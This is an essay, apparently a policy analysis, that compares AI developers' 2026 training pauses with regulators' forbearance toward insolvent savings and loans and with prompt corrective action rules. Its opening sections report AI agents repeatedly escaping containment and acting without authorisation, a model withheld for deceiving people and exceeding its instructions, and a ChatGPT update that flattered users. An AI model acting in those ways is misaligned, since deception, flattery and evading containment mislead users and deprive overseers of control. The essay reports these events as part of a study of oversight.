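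Anthropic's delay raised a similar doubt. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Archimedes asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its time and computing power on later training stages. In that case, the "delay" might be a normal part of its schedule. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

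Young's reply is reasonable, although an employee can report a pause as fake only if it is clearly fake. If Anthropic had always planned to start pretraining in December but said it had delayed the start from November, very few people would know, and they might disagree about what the plan had been. Anthropic now has embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could settle whether a pause was real by publishing the training schedule from before and after the decision.

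Roger Dearnaley, also commenting on the post, pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and safety. This is harder to dismiss as publicity than a six-week delay, because a company that reassigns researchers loses their work on its next product while they are away.

Good publicity may nevertheless have made up for much of the cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement, adding more than $200 billion to its market value. One day's trading in a newly listed stock can't show why investors bought, and other news may have mattered more. But the rise doesn't support the fear that shareholders would punish any halt. If investors do reward caution, companies will find short halts easier, but we will learn less from them about how a company would behave when caution would lose it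 a lot of money.

OpenAI's September announcements are harder to explain as marketing. The company told the public that its agents had escaped again after a supposed fix, and then that its newest model deceived people. It could have dropped GPT-6.1 Astra with a vague remark about quality. Some of the bad news would have come out anyway, because by late October OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, but the company still disclosed more than it needed to if it only wanted to look responsible.

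The company still decides when a halt ends. In August, OpenAI judged its research systems secure enough to restart its largest run, and within a month it had another containment failure. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under a binding rule of this kind, a run would stop by default and continue only if somebody had made the case for it. But OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", and it was still working on a framework to put the idea into practice.

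### Employees who doubt the strongest models

On 24 November, six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the ones the companies sold, and had been difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

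The report suggests that the halts of 2026 responded to real fears inside the companies, but it doesn't establish how many employees hold these views, or how many of them work closely enough with the models to know. The fears had been building for months. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted the head of another technology company as saying that researchers had found the problem to be "more long-term and widespread" than they first thought.

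Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The company would give up all sales of its best model but could still use it to write code and develop the next one, which may be worth more than the sales, so this might be less of a halt than it looked. Customers and outside researchers would lose their chance to discover the model's faults. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

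Neither company's leaders have accepted that training should stop. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

### Launches that went ahead despite warnings

Companies have also released models despite doubts among their own staff. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024) that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush. The Post's unnamed sources said the team had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks before a launch date set by the company's leaders, and that OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party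 before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The later case involves a smaller danger but better evidence, because OpenAI described it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. Some of its expert testers had warned beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the formal tests looked good and users in a trial had liked the new version. It began withdrawing the update three days later and admitted that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

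Critics made broader accusations around the same time. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports claims that OpenAI had lowered its standards to release models faster and had published its safety tests late. Twelve former employees also argued in a court filing that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners. These claims are hard to weigh without details of particular decisions, whereas the flattery case shows how a warning was overruled. The testers had only an impression, the numbers were favourable, and nobody had agreed beforehand that an impression could stop a launch.

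OpenAI later changed that rule. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the formal metrics looked good, and to treat problems such as deception as reasons to stop. Seventeen months after the flattering update, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and for exceeding its instructions.

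## Why did bank supervisors let insolvent savings and loans stay open?

In every case so far, the company that decided whether to stop would also have lost money by stopping. Public officials can make the decision instead, as they did for American savings and loans in the 1980s. These supervisors took no share of the profits, could calculate a firm's capital ratio from its accounts, and had legal powers to act when the ratio fell too low. They still left hundreds of insolvent firms open, some for five years or more. The failures of 1986 to 1995 eventually cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion.

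### How rising interest rates made the industry insolvent

A savings and loan, or thrift, took deposits and lent the money to home buyers. Its mortgages typically ran for decades at a fixed rate, but it had to pay depositors whatever rate would keep them from leaving. In 1980 about 4,000 federally insured thrifts held $604 billion in assets, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter in a history of the 1980s by the FDIC, which insures commercial banks. Thrifts had their own supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which also ran their deposit insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC).

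In October 1979 the Federal Reserve committed itself to bringing down inflation, and interest rates rose sharply. The rate on three-month Treasury bills peaked at 16.3 percent in May 1981. If a savings and loan had lent $100,000 at 8 percent, a buyer might offer only $80,000 for that mortgage once new loans paid much more. The savings and loan still owed its depositors $100,000, so it was insolvent at market prices even if the borrower never missed a payment. Its books, however, still showed the mortgage at full value.

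The thrift industry earned $781 million in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Over those two years its tangible capital, which excludes goodwill and similar assets, fell from 5.3 percent of total assets to 0.5 percent. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts holding about a third of the industry's assets were insolvent even at book value. At market prices the position was far worse. *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (DeGennaro and Thomson, 1992) cites the economist Edward Kane's estimate that the insurance fund faced more than $100 billion in hidden losses in 1982. Richard Pratt, a former chairman of the Bank Board, later gave Congress a similar figure.

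The FSLIC had $6.3 billion in reserves. A national commission estimated in 1993 that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, four times what the fund had.

### Changing the rules until the thrifts complied

Forbearance usually means that a supervisor declines to enforce a rule a firm has broken. The Bank Board often avoided having to do this by changing the rule first.

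| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 1980 | The Board cut required capital from 5 to 4 percent of insured deposits |
| September 1981 | The Board let thrifts spread a loss on the sale of a mortgage over ten years and count the part not yet recorded as an asset |
| September 1981 | The FSLIC began buying certificates from troubled thrifts, usually with promissory notes, and the thrifts counted the certificates as capital |
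| January 1982 | The Board cut required capital again, to 3 percent |
| July 1982 | The Board let thrifts write off goodwill over as long as 40 years instead of 10 |
| Late 1982 | The Board let thrifts count a rise in the value of their own premises as capital |
| 1982 | Congress dropped the fixed range for required capital and approved a further certificate programme |

The goodwill rule allowed a thrift to report profits from buying an insolvent rival. Suppose the rival owes depositors $100,000 and its only asset is a $100,000 mortgage now worth $80,000. The buyer records the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill and writes it off over 40 years, at $500 a year. But because it expects the borrower to repay the full $100,000, it also records the $20,000 markdown as income over the life of the loan. That is usually about ten years, so the income is $2,000 a year. For a decade the buyer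 reports an extra $1,500 a year, even though it took on $20,000 more in debts than in assets. Goodwill in the industry rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up two-thirds of the capital that thrifts reported to the Board.

These changes also took away the Board's grounds for acting, because it had to wait until a thrift was insolvent under the Board's own definition. At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts had negative tangible capital, but only 71 were insolvent by that definition.

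An AI developer that can amend its own policy can do the same on a smaller scale, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

The Board's concessions were also hard to withdraw. When Congress began phasing out the goodwill rule in 1989, it pushed a number of thrifts into or close to insolvency. Many of them sued the government, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of three.

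Meanwhile, Congress and the states gave thrifts new ways to earn money. Federal laws in 1980 and 1982 let them lend more to property developers, up to the full appraised value of a project. The 1980 law also raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. From January 1983, California let the thrifts it chartered invest in real estate without limit. Some thrifts bought into casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms. However, the FDIC considers risky development loans the more likely cause of most failures after 1982.

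Development loans looked profitable from the first day. A builder who needed $1 million for two years might owe $240,000 in interest and a $40,000 fee. The thrift would lend $1.28 million and pay itself the extra $280,000 out of the loan. It could report the fee as income at once, before the builder had repaid anything. Among the fastest-growing thrifts, such fees accounted for nearly all profits in 1983 and 1984.

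Few people were checking the savings and loans. The Reagan administration encouraged the banking agencies to cut their examination staff. In 1984 the average Bank Board examiner earned $24,775, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC, and the industry regularly hired away the Board's experienced examiners. The Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers, so it pursued its strongest cases and compromised on the rest. AI regulators will have the same trouble hiring, since the people best able to judge a frontier model can earn far more by building one.

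### Gambling for resurrection

An insolvent thrift's owners have already lost their investment, so they have an incentive to take large risks, which economists call gambling for resurrection. If the thrift wins, they keep whatever remains after paying depositors, and if it loses, the deposit insurer pays.

Suppose a thrift has assets of 95 and insured deposits of 100. It can hold safe assets, or it can put everything into a property development that has a 20 percent chance of being worth 120 and will otherwise be worth 75.

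| | Safe assets | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the assets | 95 | 84 |
| Owners' expected gain | 0 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Insurer's expected loss | 5 | 0.8 × 25 = 20 |

The gamble destroys 11 of value on average, but the owners gain 4 by taking it, while the insurer loses a further 15. Depositors have no reason to object because the insurer will repay them either way, so the thrift can also attract new deposits and gamble with those.

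Owners are tempted to gamble even before their thrift is insolvent. Suppose they still have capital of *k*, and the same gamble has a 0.2 chance of adding 25 to the thrift's assets and otherwise takes away 20. If *k* is less than 20, a loss wipes the owners out, so the gamble is worth 0.2 × (*k* + 25) to them. That is more than *k* whenever *k* is below 6.25, so owners with capital of 3 would accept the gamble, while owners with capital of 10 would refuse it. A supervisor who waits until capital reaches zero therefore acts too late. The Board had cut its capital requirement to 3 percent of insured deposits.

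Some thrifts behaved much as the example predicts. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983. It raised most of the money through large certificates of deposit, on which it and other Texas thrifts paid about one percentage point more than commercial banks. Empire failed in March 1984. But not every loss came from a deliberate gamble. Many managers were new to construction lending, and the collapse of property prices in the Southwest hurt careful lenders as well as reckless ones.

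By letting insolvent thrifts keep gambling, supervisors also made it harder for competitors to stay cautious. Sound banks in Texas had to pay depositors an extra half a percentage point or more to keep them, and some banks copied the thrifts' lax lending terms to hold on to borrowers.

### Why the supervisors waited

The supervisor of the thrift in the example faces a similar gamble. Closing the thrift today means announcing a loss of 5 and explaining how it happened. If the supervisor waits and the owners gamble, the insurer has a one-in-five chance of losing nothing. Otherwise the loss is 25, but it may come to light after the supervisor has left.

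Kane's book *The S&L Insurance Mess* (1989) centres on this conflict of interest. As DeGennaro and Thomson summarise his argument, supervisors should act for taxpayers, but they must also satisfy politicians and the industry, and they have interests of their own. A later study, *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess*, applies the argument to the Board's accounting. The official measures overstated what thrifts were worth, so the FSLIC did not have to record the losses building up in its fund, which protected the reputations and careers of its top officials.

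Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) cite Boot and Thakor (1993) for a related theory, that a supervisor may delay acting to hide weak skills or bad past decisions. The public can't easily tell how good a supervisor is, but it notices when a bank fails, so closing one may damage the reputation of the official who orders it even if it saves taxpayers money. A government agency that had approved an AI model would have the same reason to hesitate before ordering its withdrawal.

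These theories assume that supervisors could have acted. In the early 1980s the Bank Board could not have closed most of the insolvent thrifts, because the FSLIC could not have repaid their depositors. The administration opposed spending cash on the problem. The Treasury and the budget office urged the Board to use promissory notes and other methods that would not immediately increase the federal deficit. When officials tried to rebuild the FSLIC's fund in 1986 and 1987, the industry fought them. Congress then let the FSLIC borrow $10.8 billion, but no more than $3.75 billion in any 12 months. By then the fund already had a deficit of $6.3 billion.

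Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. This was a reasonable guess in 1981, and it was partly right. Rates fell sharply after the summer of 1982, and the industry as a whole made a profit in 1983. But more than a third of its assets were still in thrifts with negative tangible capital, and the Board let those thrifts grow along with the others.

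The shortage of money seems to matter in other countries too. In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç (2011) followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks. They estimated the rate at which governments intervened in surviving banks, allowing for weak banks that disappeared because another bank bought them. The rate was 15 to 40 percent higher in a country where the other banks were fairly strong (the 75th percentile) than in one where they were fairly weak (the 25th). The difference was larger when the government had a large budget deficit.

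A government is therefore less likely to act against a failing bank when many others are failing too. Brown and Dinç controlled for economic conditions and financial crises, but it is hard to separate so many influences with only 40 interventions. If the finding carries over to AI, a regulator would find it easier to stop one developer whose rivals had adequate safeguards than one of five that all lacked them.

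### Political pressure and lenient local supervisors

When the Board tried to restrain fast-growing thrifts in 1984, the industry, the administration and key members of Congress bitterly opposed it. The best-known intervention concerned Lincoln Savings and Loan, whose chairman, Charles Keating, had made $1.3 million in political contributions to five US senators. Liu and Ngo (2014), in *Elections, political competition and bank failure*, recount that the five were accused of improperly intervening in the Board's 1987 investigation of Lincoln. The Senate Ethics Committee found that three had substantially and improperly interfered, and criticised the other two for poor judgement. Lincoln stayed open until 1989, and its collapse cost the federal government more than $3 billion.

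One scandal can't show how common such pressure is, so Liu and Ngo looked at the timing of bank failures around elections for state governor. States hold these elections in different years, on schedules unrelated to the health of their banks, so if politics played no part, banks should be as likely to fail before an election as at any other time. Using 1,966 failures between 1976 and 2010, they found that a bank was about 45 percent less likely to fail in the year before an election. Where the governor's party controlled both houses of the state legislature, the reduction was more than twice as large.

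The design makes coincidence an unlikely explanation, but it does not show who delayed the closures or how. Both are known in one later case. In January 2009, long after a 1991 law meant to end such delays, the FDIC tried to seize AmTrust, a thrift in Cleveland. A local congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure. AmTrust failed 11 months later and cost the insurance fund $2 billion.

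Supervisors can be lenient without pressure from politicians. The Board was supposed to supervise the thrifts and also promote home ownership through them, and the thrifts owned the regional banks whose staff supervised them. A thrift lobbyist later wrote that his organisation had helped write the supervisory law and had probably given the industry too much protection.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found a way to measure how much the identity of the supervisor matters. Since the 1990s, federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining most state-chartered banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and give the same kind of rating, which covers capital, the quality of loans, management and other matters. Because the schedule is fixed, neither side can choose to visit a bank in its better years, so a consistent difference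 between their ratings must come mostly from the supervisors. The main sample covers 1996 to 2010 and leaves out the largest banks and those already in serious trouble, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed those downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest on the rating for management, where supervisors have the most discretion. The gap also grew when the local economy was weak, which is when a lenient rating does the most harm. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and those failures cost more to resolve.

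Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that state officials went easy on banks in the hope of working for them later. Concern for the local economy explained more of the leniency, and a lack of money and trained staff also contributed. Finding honest regulators may therefore not solve the problem, because an honest official who worries about jobs may still give a weak bank another year. An official who worries about losing a technological race could be as lenient with an AI developer. The finding about management ratings is also relevant, since most capability thresholds leave at least as much to judgement as those ratings do.

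### What the delay cost

The difference between the $25 billion that closures might have cost in early 1983 and the final $153 billion is a poor measure of what forbearance cost. The larger figure includes losses from thrifts that were solvent in 1983 or did not yet exist, and a dollar paid in 1990 was worth much less than one paid in 1983.

DeGennaro and Thomson made a fairer comparison by choosing the thrifts before knowing which would fail. They began with the 996 thrifts that did not meet their capital requirements at the end of 1979 and dropped 44 that closed or merged during 1980. They estimated the market value of each remaining thrift's balance sheet and found that all but 55 of the 952 were already insolvent. Closing the insolvent thrifts in 1980 would have cost about $8.4 billion, including administrative and legal expenses, which was still more than the FSLIC's reserves of $6.5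 billion.

By July 1992, 361 of the 952 thrifts had closed as separate firms, at a cost of $49.7 billion. Discounted back to 1980, this came to $20.3 billion, more than twice the estimated cost of acting promptly and above the highest estimate, $14.7 billion. The $20.3 billion excludes the cost of 103 other thrifts that merged into firms outside the sample which later failed, and the losses still building up in thrifts that remained open.

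Two other studies reached conflicting conclusions about the cost of forbearance. A Congressional Budget Office study described by DeGennaro and Thomson estimated that closing thrifts as soon as their tangible capital ran out could have saved up to $66 billion in 1990 dollars. But it counted only thrifts that failed, so it left out what the government would have spent closing those that later recovered. Benston and Carhill (1992) concluded that forbearance was not costly.

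The choice of date probably explains some of the disagreement. At the end of 1979 interest rates had not yet peaked, so closing thrifts was still fairly cheap. Kane estimated that hidden losses exceeded $100 billion by 1982. If most of the eventual $153 billion cost fell due around 1990, it was worth roughly $80 billion in 1982, discounted at 8 percent a year. On these rough figures, the government might have lost more by selling every insolvent thrift's mortgages at 1982 prices than it did by waiting.

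However, the government could have taken over the insolvent thrifts without selling their mortgages, and kept the gains when interest rates fell. DeGennaro and Thomson point out that under forbearance the public bore the losses of the thrifts that failed, while private owners kept the gains of those that recovered. A takeover would also have stopped the owners from gambling, although the FSLIC would have struggled to find competent managers for hundreds of firms at once.

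### Some thrifts recovered

Rudolph (1989), cited by DeGennaro and Thomson, found that of 237 thrifts that were insolvent under ordinary accounting rules at the end of 1982, 68 were solvent five years later. Another 77 were still insolvent, 69 had merged, and 23 had closed or needed help from the deposit insurer. Closing all 237 in 1982 would therefore have destroyed some firms that later recovered. But the 29 percent that recovered did so as interest rates fell by far more than supervisors could have counted on, and many of the recoveries were weak. In a similar group that federal auditors followed to 1986, 65 of 222 thrifts became solvent again, and only 25 of those had capital above 3 percent of assets.

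Closing hundreds of lenders at once would also have carried risks that no estimate for a single thrift includes. The insolvent firms of 1982 held $220 billion in assets, and selling them quickly could have pushed down the price of every other lender's mortgages. Depositors elsewhere might also have panicked. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* warns that a "triggerhappy" approach to weak banks could cause a collapse that supervisors might have avoided. It concludes that occasional forbearance can do more good than harm in countries with sophisticated regulation, but supervisors in developing countries should have less freedom to use it, partly because their information is worse. By that reasoning, AI regulators should also have little freedom to use forbearance, because their tests are much less informative than a bank's accounts.

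Forbearance helped local economies for a time. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares states where supervisors were more and less forbearing during the S&L crisis. It uses a historical accident to separate the effect of forbearance from the reasons for it. One type of bank charter had spread to only some states in the 1800s, and this influenced how much forbearance each state received in the 1980s. States with more forbearance had more lending and property activity at first, but larger falls in credit, property and output once forbearance ended in 1989. The study estimates that stricter policy could have avoided the recession of 1990 and 1991. That is a strong conclusion to draw from differences between states, but the pattern is evidence against the idea that forbearance spared the economy pain.

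The best argument for forbearance is the record of mutual savings banks, which also held old mortgages at low rates and were hurt by the same rise in interest rates as the crisis began. Their insurer, the FDIC, let some stay open and even bought certificates from them that counted as capital. Some later failed, but they cost a small fraction of what the S&Ls did. The FDIC attributes this to having enough money to close the worst banks and to keeping the others "on a tight leash". It is describing its own record, but the national commission of 1993 reached a similar view, crediting limits on growth and less use of accounting tricks.

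The Bank Board restricted growth at weak thrifts only after Empire failed in 1984. The industry's growth rate then fell from nearly 20 percent that year to less than 10 percent in 1985, but the thrifts already held many of the loans that would ruin them.

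## How does prompt corrective action force a supervisor to act?

In December 1991, Congress enacted prompt corrective action, which took away much of the discretion that had let the Bank Board wait. The system sorts banks into five categories by capital ratio and prescribes certain steps for each. Once a bank falls into the lowest category, its supervisor has 90 days to close it or to explain in writing, with the FDIC's agreement, why another action would work better.

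### A proposal modelled on loan contracts

The economists George Benston and George Kaufman developed the idea in 1986 and 1987 for a project at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. They called it structured early intervention and resolution and published it in *Risk and solvency regulation of depository institutions* (1988).

Benston and Kaufman wanted to change the behaviour of both banks and supervisors. Other reformers wanted to shrink deposit insurance, which Congress would not accept, or to charge risky banks more for it, which would not have stopped supervisors from delaying action. Benston and Kaufman's later history of the reform, *Deposit insurance reform in the FDIC Improvement Act* (1998), compares their plan to the terms that banks impose on their own borrowers. A bank that lends to a company usually reserves the right to step in if the company's finances weaken,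 well before bankruptcy. Insured depositors have little reason to demand such terms from a bank, so the supervisor has to demand them on the depositors' behalf.

Their proposal sorted banks into four zones by capital as a share of assets. A bank at 10 percent or more would face only light supervision. Between 10 and 6 percent, the supervisor could restrict the bank's growth, stop its dividends and ask for a plan to raise capital. Between 6 and 3 percent, the supervisor would have to impose harsher limits. Below 3 percent, it would have to sell, merge or liquidate the bank quickly.

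Closing a bank while it still has capital is less harsh than it may seem, because any money left after paying depositors would go to the shareholders. Shareholders who thought the bank was worth more could put in new money before its capital fell to 3 percent of assets. Early closure also leaves the owners less time to gamble. In the previous section's invented example, they were tempted to gamble once capital fell to about 6 percent of assets. By coincidence, Benston and Kaufman's compulsory limits would have started at that point.

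The 10 percent figure came from companies without deposit insurance. Insurers and finance companies generally held capital of 10 to 25 percent of assets because their creditors insisted on it. Banks' capital had fallen to about 6 percent of assets in the 1980s.

### What Congress and the supervisors weakened

The Senate considered a version in 1990 but did not adopt it. By 1991, bank failures had effectively wiped out the FDIC's reserves, and the plan appealed to Congress because it seemed likely to limit future losses without radically changing banking. The plan became section 131 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act.

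The supervisors opposed the law. William Seidman, who chaired the FDIC, called it "the Credit Crunch Enhancement Act of 1991". According to Benston and Kaufman, the supervisors correctly saw that it would reduce their power, and they softened many of its provisions before it passed. During the hearings, Congress lengthened the delay before compulsory closure and allowed limited waivers.

Congress also let the supervisors choose nearly all the numbers. The only capital ratio it fixed was a floor for the lowest category, which must include any bank whose tangible equity (capital without goodwill) is below 2 percent of its assets. The law also caps the closure point at 65 percent of the minimum leverage ratio, so with that minimum at 4 percent, supervisors can set the closure point no higher than 2.6 percent. To reach Benston and Kaufman's 3 percent, they would have to raise the minimum to about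 4.6 percent. They chose 2 percent, the lowest figure the law allows.

Supervisors set the other thresholds so low that almost every bank counted as adequately capitalised or better, even before the industry had fully recovered. The Bank Board had cut its capital requirement twice in the early 1980s, and the new law still let supervisors lower the thresholds for every category except the last.

The other major part of the proposal to be lost was market-value accounting, which would have exposed the thrifts' hidden losses on old mortgages. Congress asked supervisors to develop estimates of market value where "feasible and practical", and they soon decided that such estimates were neither. As a result, a bank can be insolvent at market prices well before its books show capital of 2 percent. In the years around the law's passage, the FDIC lost an average of nearly 14 percent of a failed bank's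 assets. If a bank's books show capital of 2 percent and its failure costs the insurer 14 percent of its assets, those assets were worth far less than the books showed, or lost a lot of value in the closure. The Federal Reserve (2026) proposed in March to make certain large banks reflect unrealised gains and losses, which would restore a small part of the original idea.

### The five categories today

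The leverage ratio divides a bank's core (tier 1) capital by its total assets. The risk-based ratios divide capital by assets weighted for risk, so a government bond counts for less than a business loan. The thresholds below come from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, the federal regulations for national banks and savings associations as of July 2026. The Federal Reserve applies the same thresholds to the banks it supervises, according to eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*.

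| Category | Leverage ratio | Total risk-based | Tier 1 risk-based | Common equity risk-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% |
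| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | – | – | – |

A bank falls to a lower capital category if any one of its ratios misses the threshold. The leverage thresholds are the same as in the 1990s, but supervisors have since raised the tier 1 risk-based thresholds and added the common equity column.

Two recent changes loosened the rules for particular groups of banks. The largest banks used to need a 6 percent supplementary leverage ratio (a broader version of the leverage ratio) to count as well capitalised. Supervisors removed that test from 1 April 2026, according to *Modifications to the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Standards* (2025), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. These banks now have a smaller buffer. A bank that falls into it faces limits on dividends and bonuses but stays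 in the same category.

The other change affects small banks that choose to report a single leverage ratio instead of the risk-based ratios. These banks count as well capitalised if their leverage ratio is high enough. OCC's *Agencies Finalize Changes to Community Bank Leverage Ratio* (2026) reports that supervisors lowered the requirement from 9 to 8 percent on 1 July 2026. A bank that temporarily falls short now has four quarters to recover instead of two.

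The next table separates the steps that the law requires from those it leaves to the supervisor.

| Category | Required | Left to the supervisor's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Well or adequately capitalised | No dividend, share buyback or management fee that would leave the bank undercapitalised | Stricter treatment of an unsafe bank |
| Undercapitalised | A capital restoration plan; limits on growth; permission for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business; close monitoring | Any step from the next row |
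| Significantly undercapitalised | All of the above; at least one further step chosen by the supervisor; approval for executives' bonuses and pay rises | Which step, such as a sale of shares, a merger, a smaller balance sheet or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | A receiver, a conservator or an approved alternative within 90 days; from day 60, no payments on subordinated debt (debt that ranks behind other creditors) | The alternative, if the FDIC agrees |

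Supervisors can also treat a bank as if it were one category lower if they find it unsafe or if it has not corrected a poor rating in an area such as management or loan quality. They must first give the bank notice and a chance to be heard. They can use this discretion only to treat a bank more harshly, not to move it up a category when its ratios are too low. They also cannot use it to classify a bank as critically undercapitalised, because that depends only on the capital ratio. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that new standards issued in August direct examiners to focus on material financial risks, which could make downgrades for poor management rarer.

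### One bank on the way down

Suppose a bank's assets stay at $1 billion and its risk-based ratios never trigger restrictions. It starts with $52 million in capital, a leverage ratio of 5.2 percent, so it is well capitalised. Under these rules, it can open branches and grow without permission. It could also pay out about $12 million, nearly a quarter of its capital, before reaching the limit on dividends.

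The bank's property loans then go bad. As its capital ratio falls from 5 to 4 percent, it is still adequately capitalised, and little changes. In the 1990s a bank in this range needed the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, which a middleman gathers from savers elsewhere. Congress reformed the rules on these deposits in July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Key Financial Services Provisions in the ROAD to Housing Act* (2026).

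On 1 March, the bank's leverage ratio is 3.8 percent, so it is undercapitalised and its dividends stop. It generally has 45 days, until 15 April, to submit a plan for restoring its capital, with a target for each year. The supervisor then generally has 60 days, until 14 June, to decide whether to accept the plan. It may do so only if the assumptions are realistic, the plan is likely to work, and the bank would not take appreciably more risk. On paper, the last condition rules out gambling for resurrection, in which a weak bank takes large risks in the hope of recovering.

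A company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan. The company's liability is limited to the smaller of 5 percent of the bank's assets ($50 million) and the amount needed to meet the capital standards. If the bank broke the plan after its capital had fallen to $28 million, the company would owe about $12 million.

In the meantime, the bank's average assets may not rise from one quarter to the next unless the supervisor has accepted a plan that allows the growth and the capital ratio is rising fast enough.

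A bank that doesn't submit an acceptable plan, or materially fails to carry one out, faces the measures for the next lower category even if its capital ratio is still 3.8 percent.

On 1 September, the bank's leverage ratio is 2.8 percent, which makes it significantly undercapitalised. The supervisor must now take at least one step from a long list. By default, it must make the bank sell shares or merge, restrict the bank's dealings with affiliated companies, and stop the bank from paying unusually high interest to attract deposits. The supervisor can skip any of these three steps if it determines that the step would not serve the law's purpose.

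The supervisor may replace the bank's managers but doesn't have to. It can order a new election for the board, or dismiss directors and senior executives who had held office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalised. A dismissed executive has 10 days to ask for reinstatement and must prove that staying would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover.

The law gives no number of days for this stage, so this is where a supervisor could most easily delay without openly breaking a deadline.

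On 1 January, the bank's tangible equity is 1.9 percent of its assets, which makes it critically undercapitalised. It needs the FDIC's written permission for any major transaction outside its usual business and for any material change in its accounting methods. Without that permission, it can't improve its results by changing how it counts, as some thrifts did. On 2 March it must stop paying its subordinated debt.

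By 1 April the supervisor must appoint either a receiver, who takes over the bank to sell it or wind it up, or a conservator, who runs it temporarily. Appointing a conservator requires the FDIC's agreement. The supervisor may take a different action only if the FDIC agrees and the supervisor documents why that action would better limit the insurance fund's long-term losses.

An extension lasts no more than 90 days. If the first began on 1 April, the supervisor would need another by 30 June and a third by 28 September, each requiring a new decision and the FDIC's agreement. If the bank's average capital from October to December is still at the critical level, the supervisor must appoint a receiver.

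Even then, the law allows one exception, for a bank that has positive net worth, has substantially complied with its plan, is profitable or has steadily improving earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The head of the supervising agency and the chair of the FDIC must also both certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail. In the 1980s, an official could keep an insolvent thrift open by doing nothing, but under the 1991 law a bank stays open through this exception only if officials keep renewing that certification.

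But all these deadlines depend on the measured ratio, which depends on how quickly the bank admits that its loans have gone bad. If it had recorded $10 million less in losses, its tangible equity on 1 January would have been 2.9 percent, and the 90 days would not have started.

### Checks on the supervisor

The law sets no fine or dismissal for officials who miss a deadline, so it relies mostly on other agencies and on publicity. Every determination it requires must be in writing, and the most important ones need the FDIC's agreement. This is sensible because the FDIC's fund pays if the bank gets worse. But the FDIC is also the main federal supervisor of many state-chartered banks, and for those it needs only its own agreement.

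If a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the supervising agency's inspector general must investigate and report within six months on why the loss occurred and how the agency applied prompt corrective action. Any member of Congress can have a copy of the report. The agency must also release it to the public on request, and cannot withhold passages merely because they reveal its internal deliberations. A loss of 14 percent on the invented bank's assets would be $140 million, so its supervisor could expect an investigation.

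Congress has exempted more bank failures from these reviews, especially when supervisors have the most failures to explain. The threshold was originally $25 million or 2 percent of the bank's assets, whichever was greater. Congress raised it to $200 million for 2010 and 2011, when banks were failing in large numbers, and then lowered it in stages to $50 million. It can rise to $75 million for a year to relieve an inspector general who expects more than 30 reviews.

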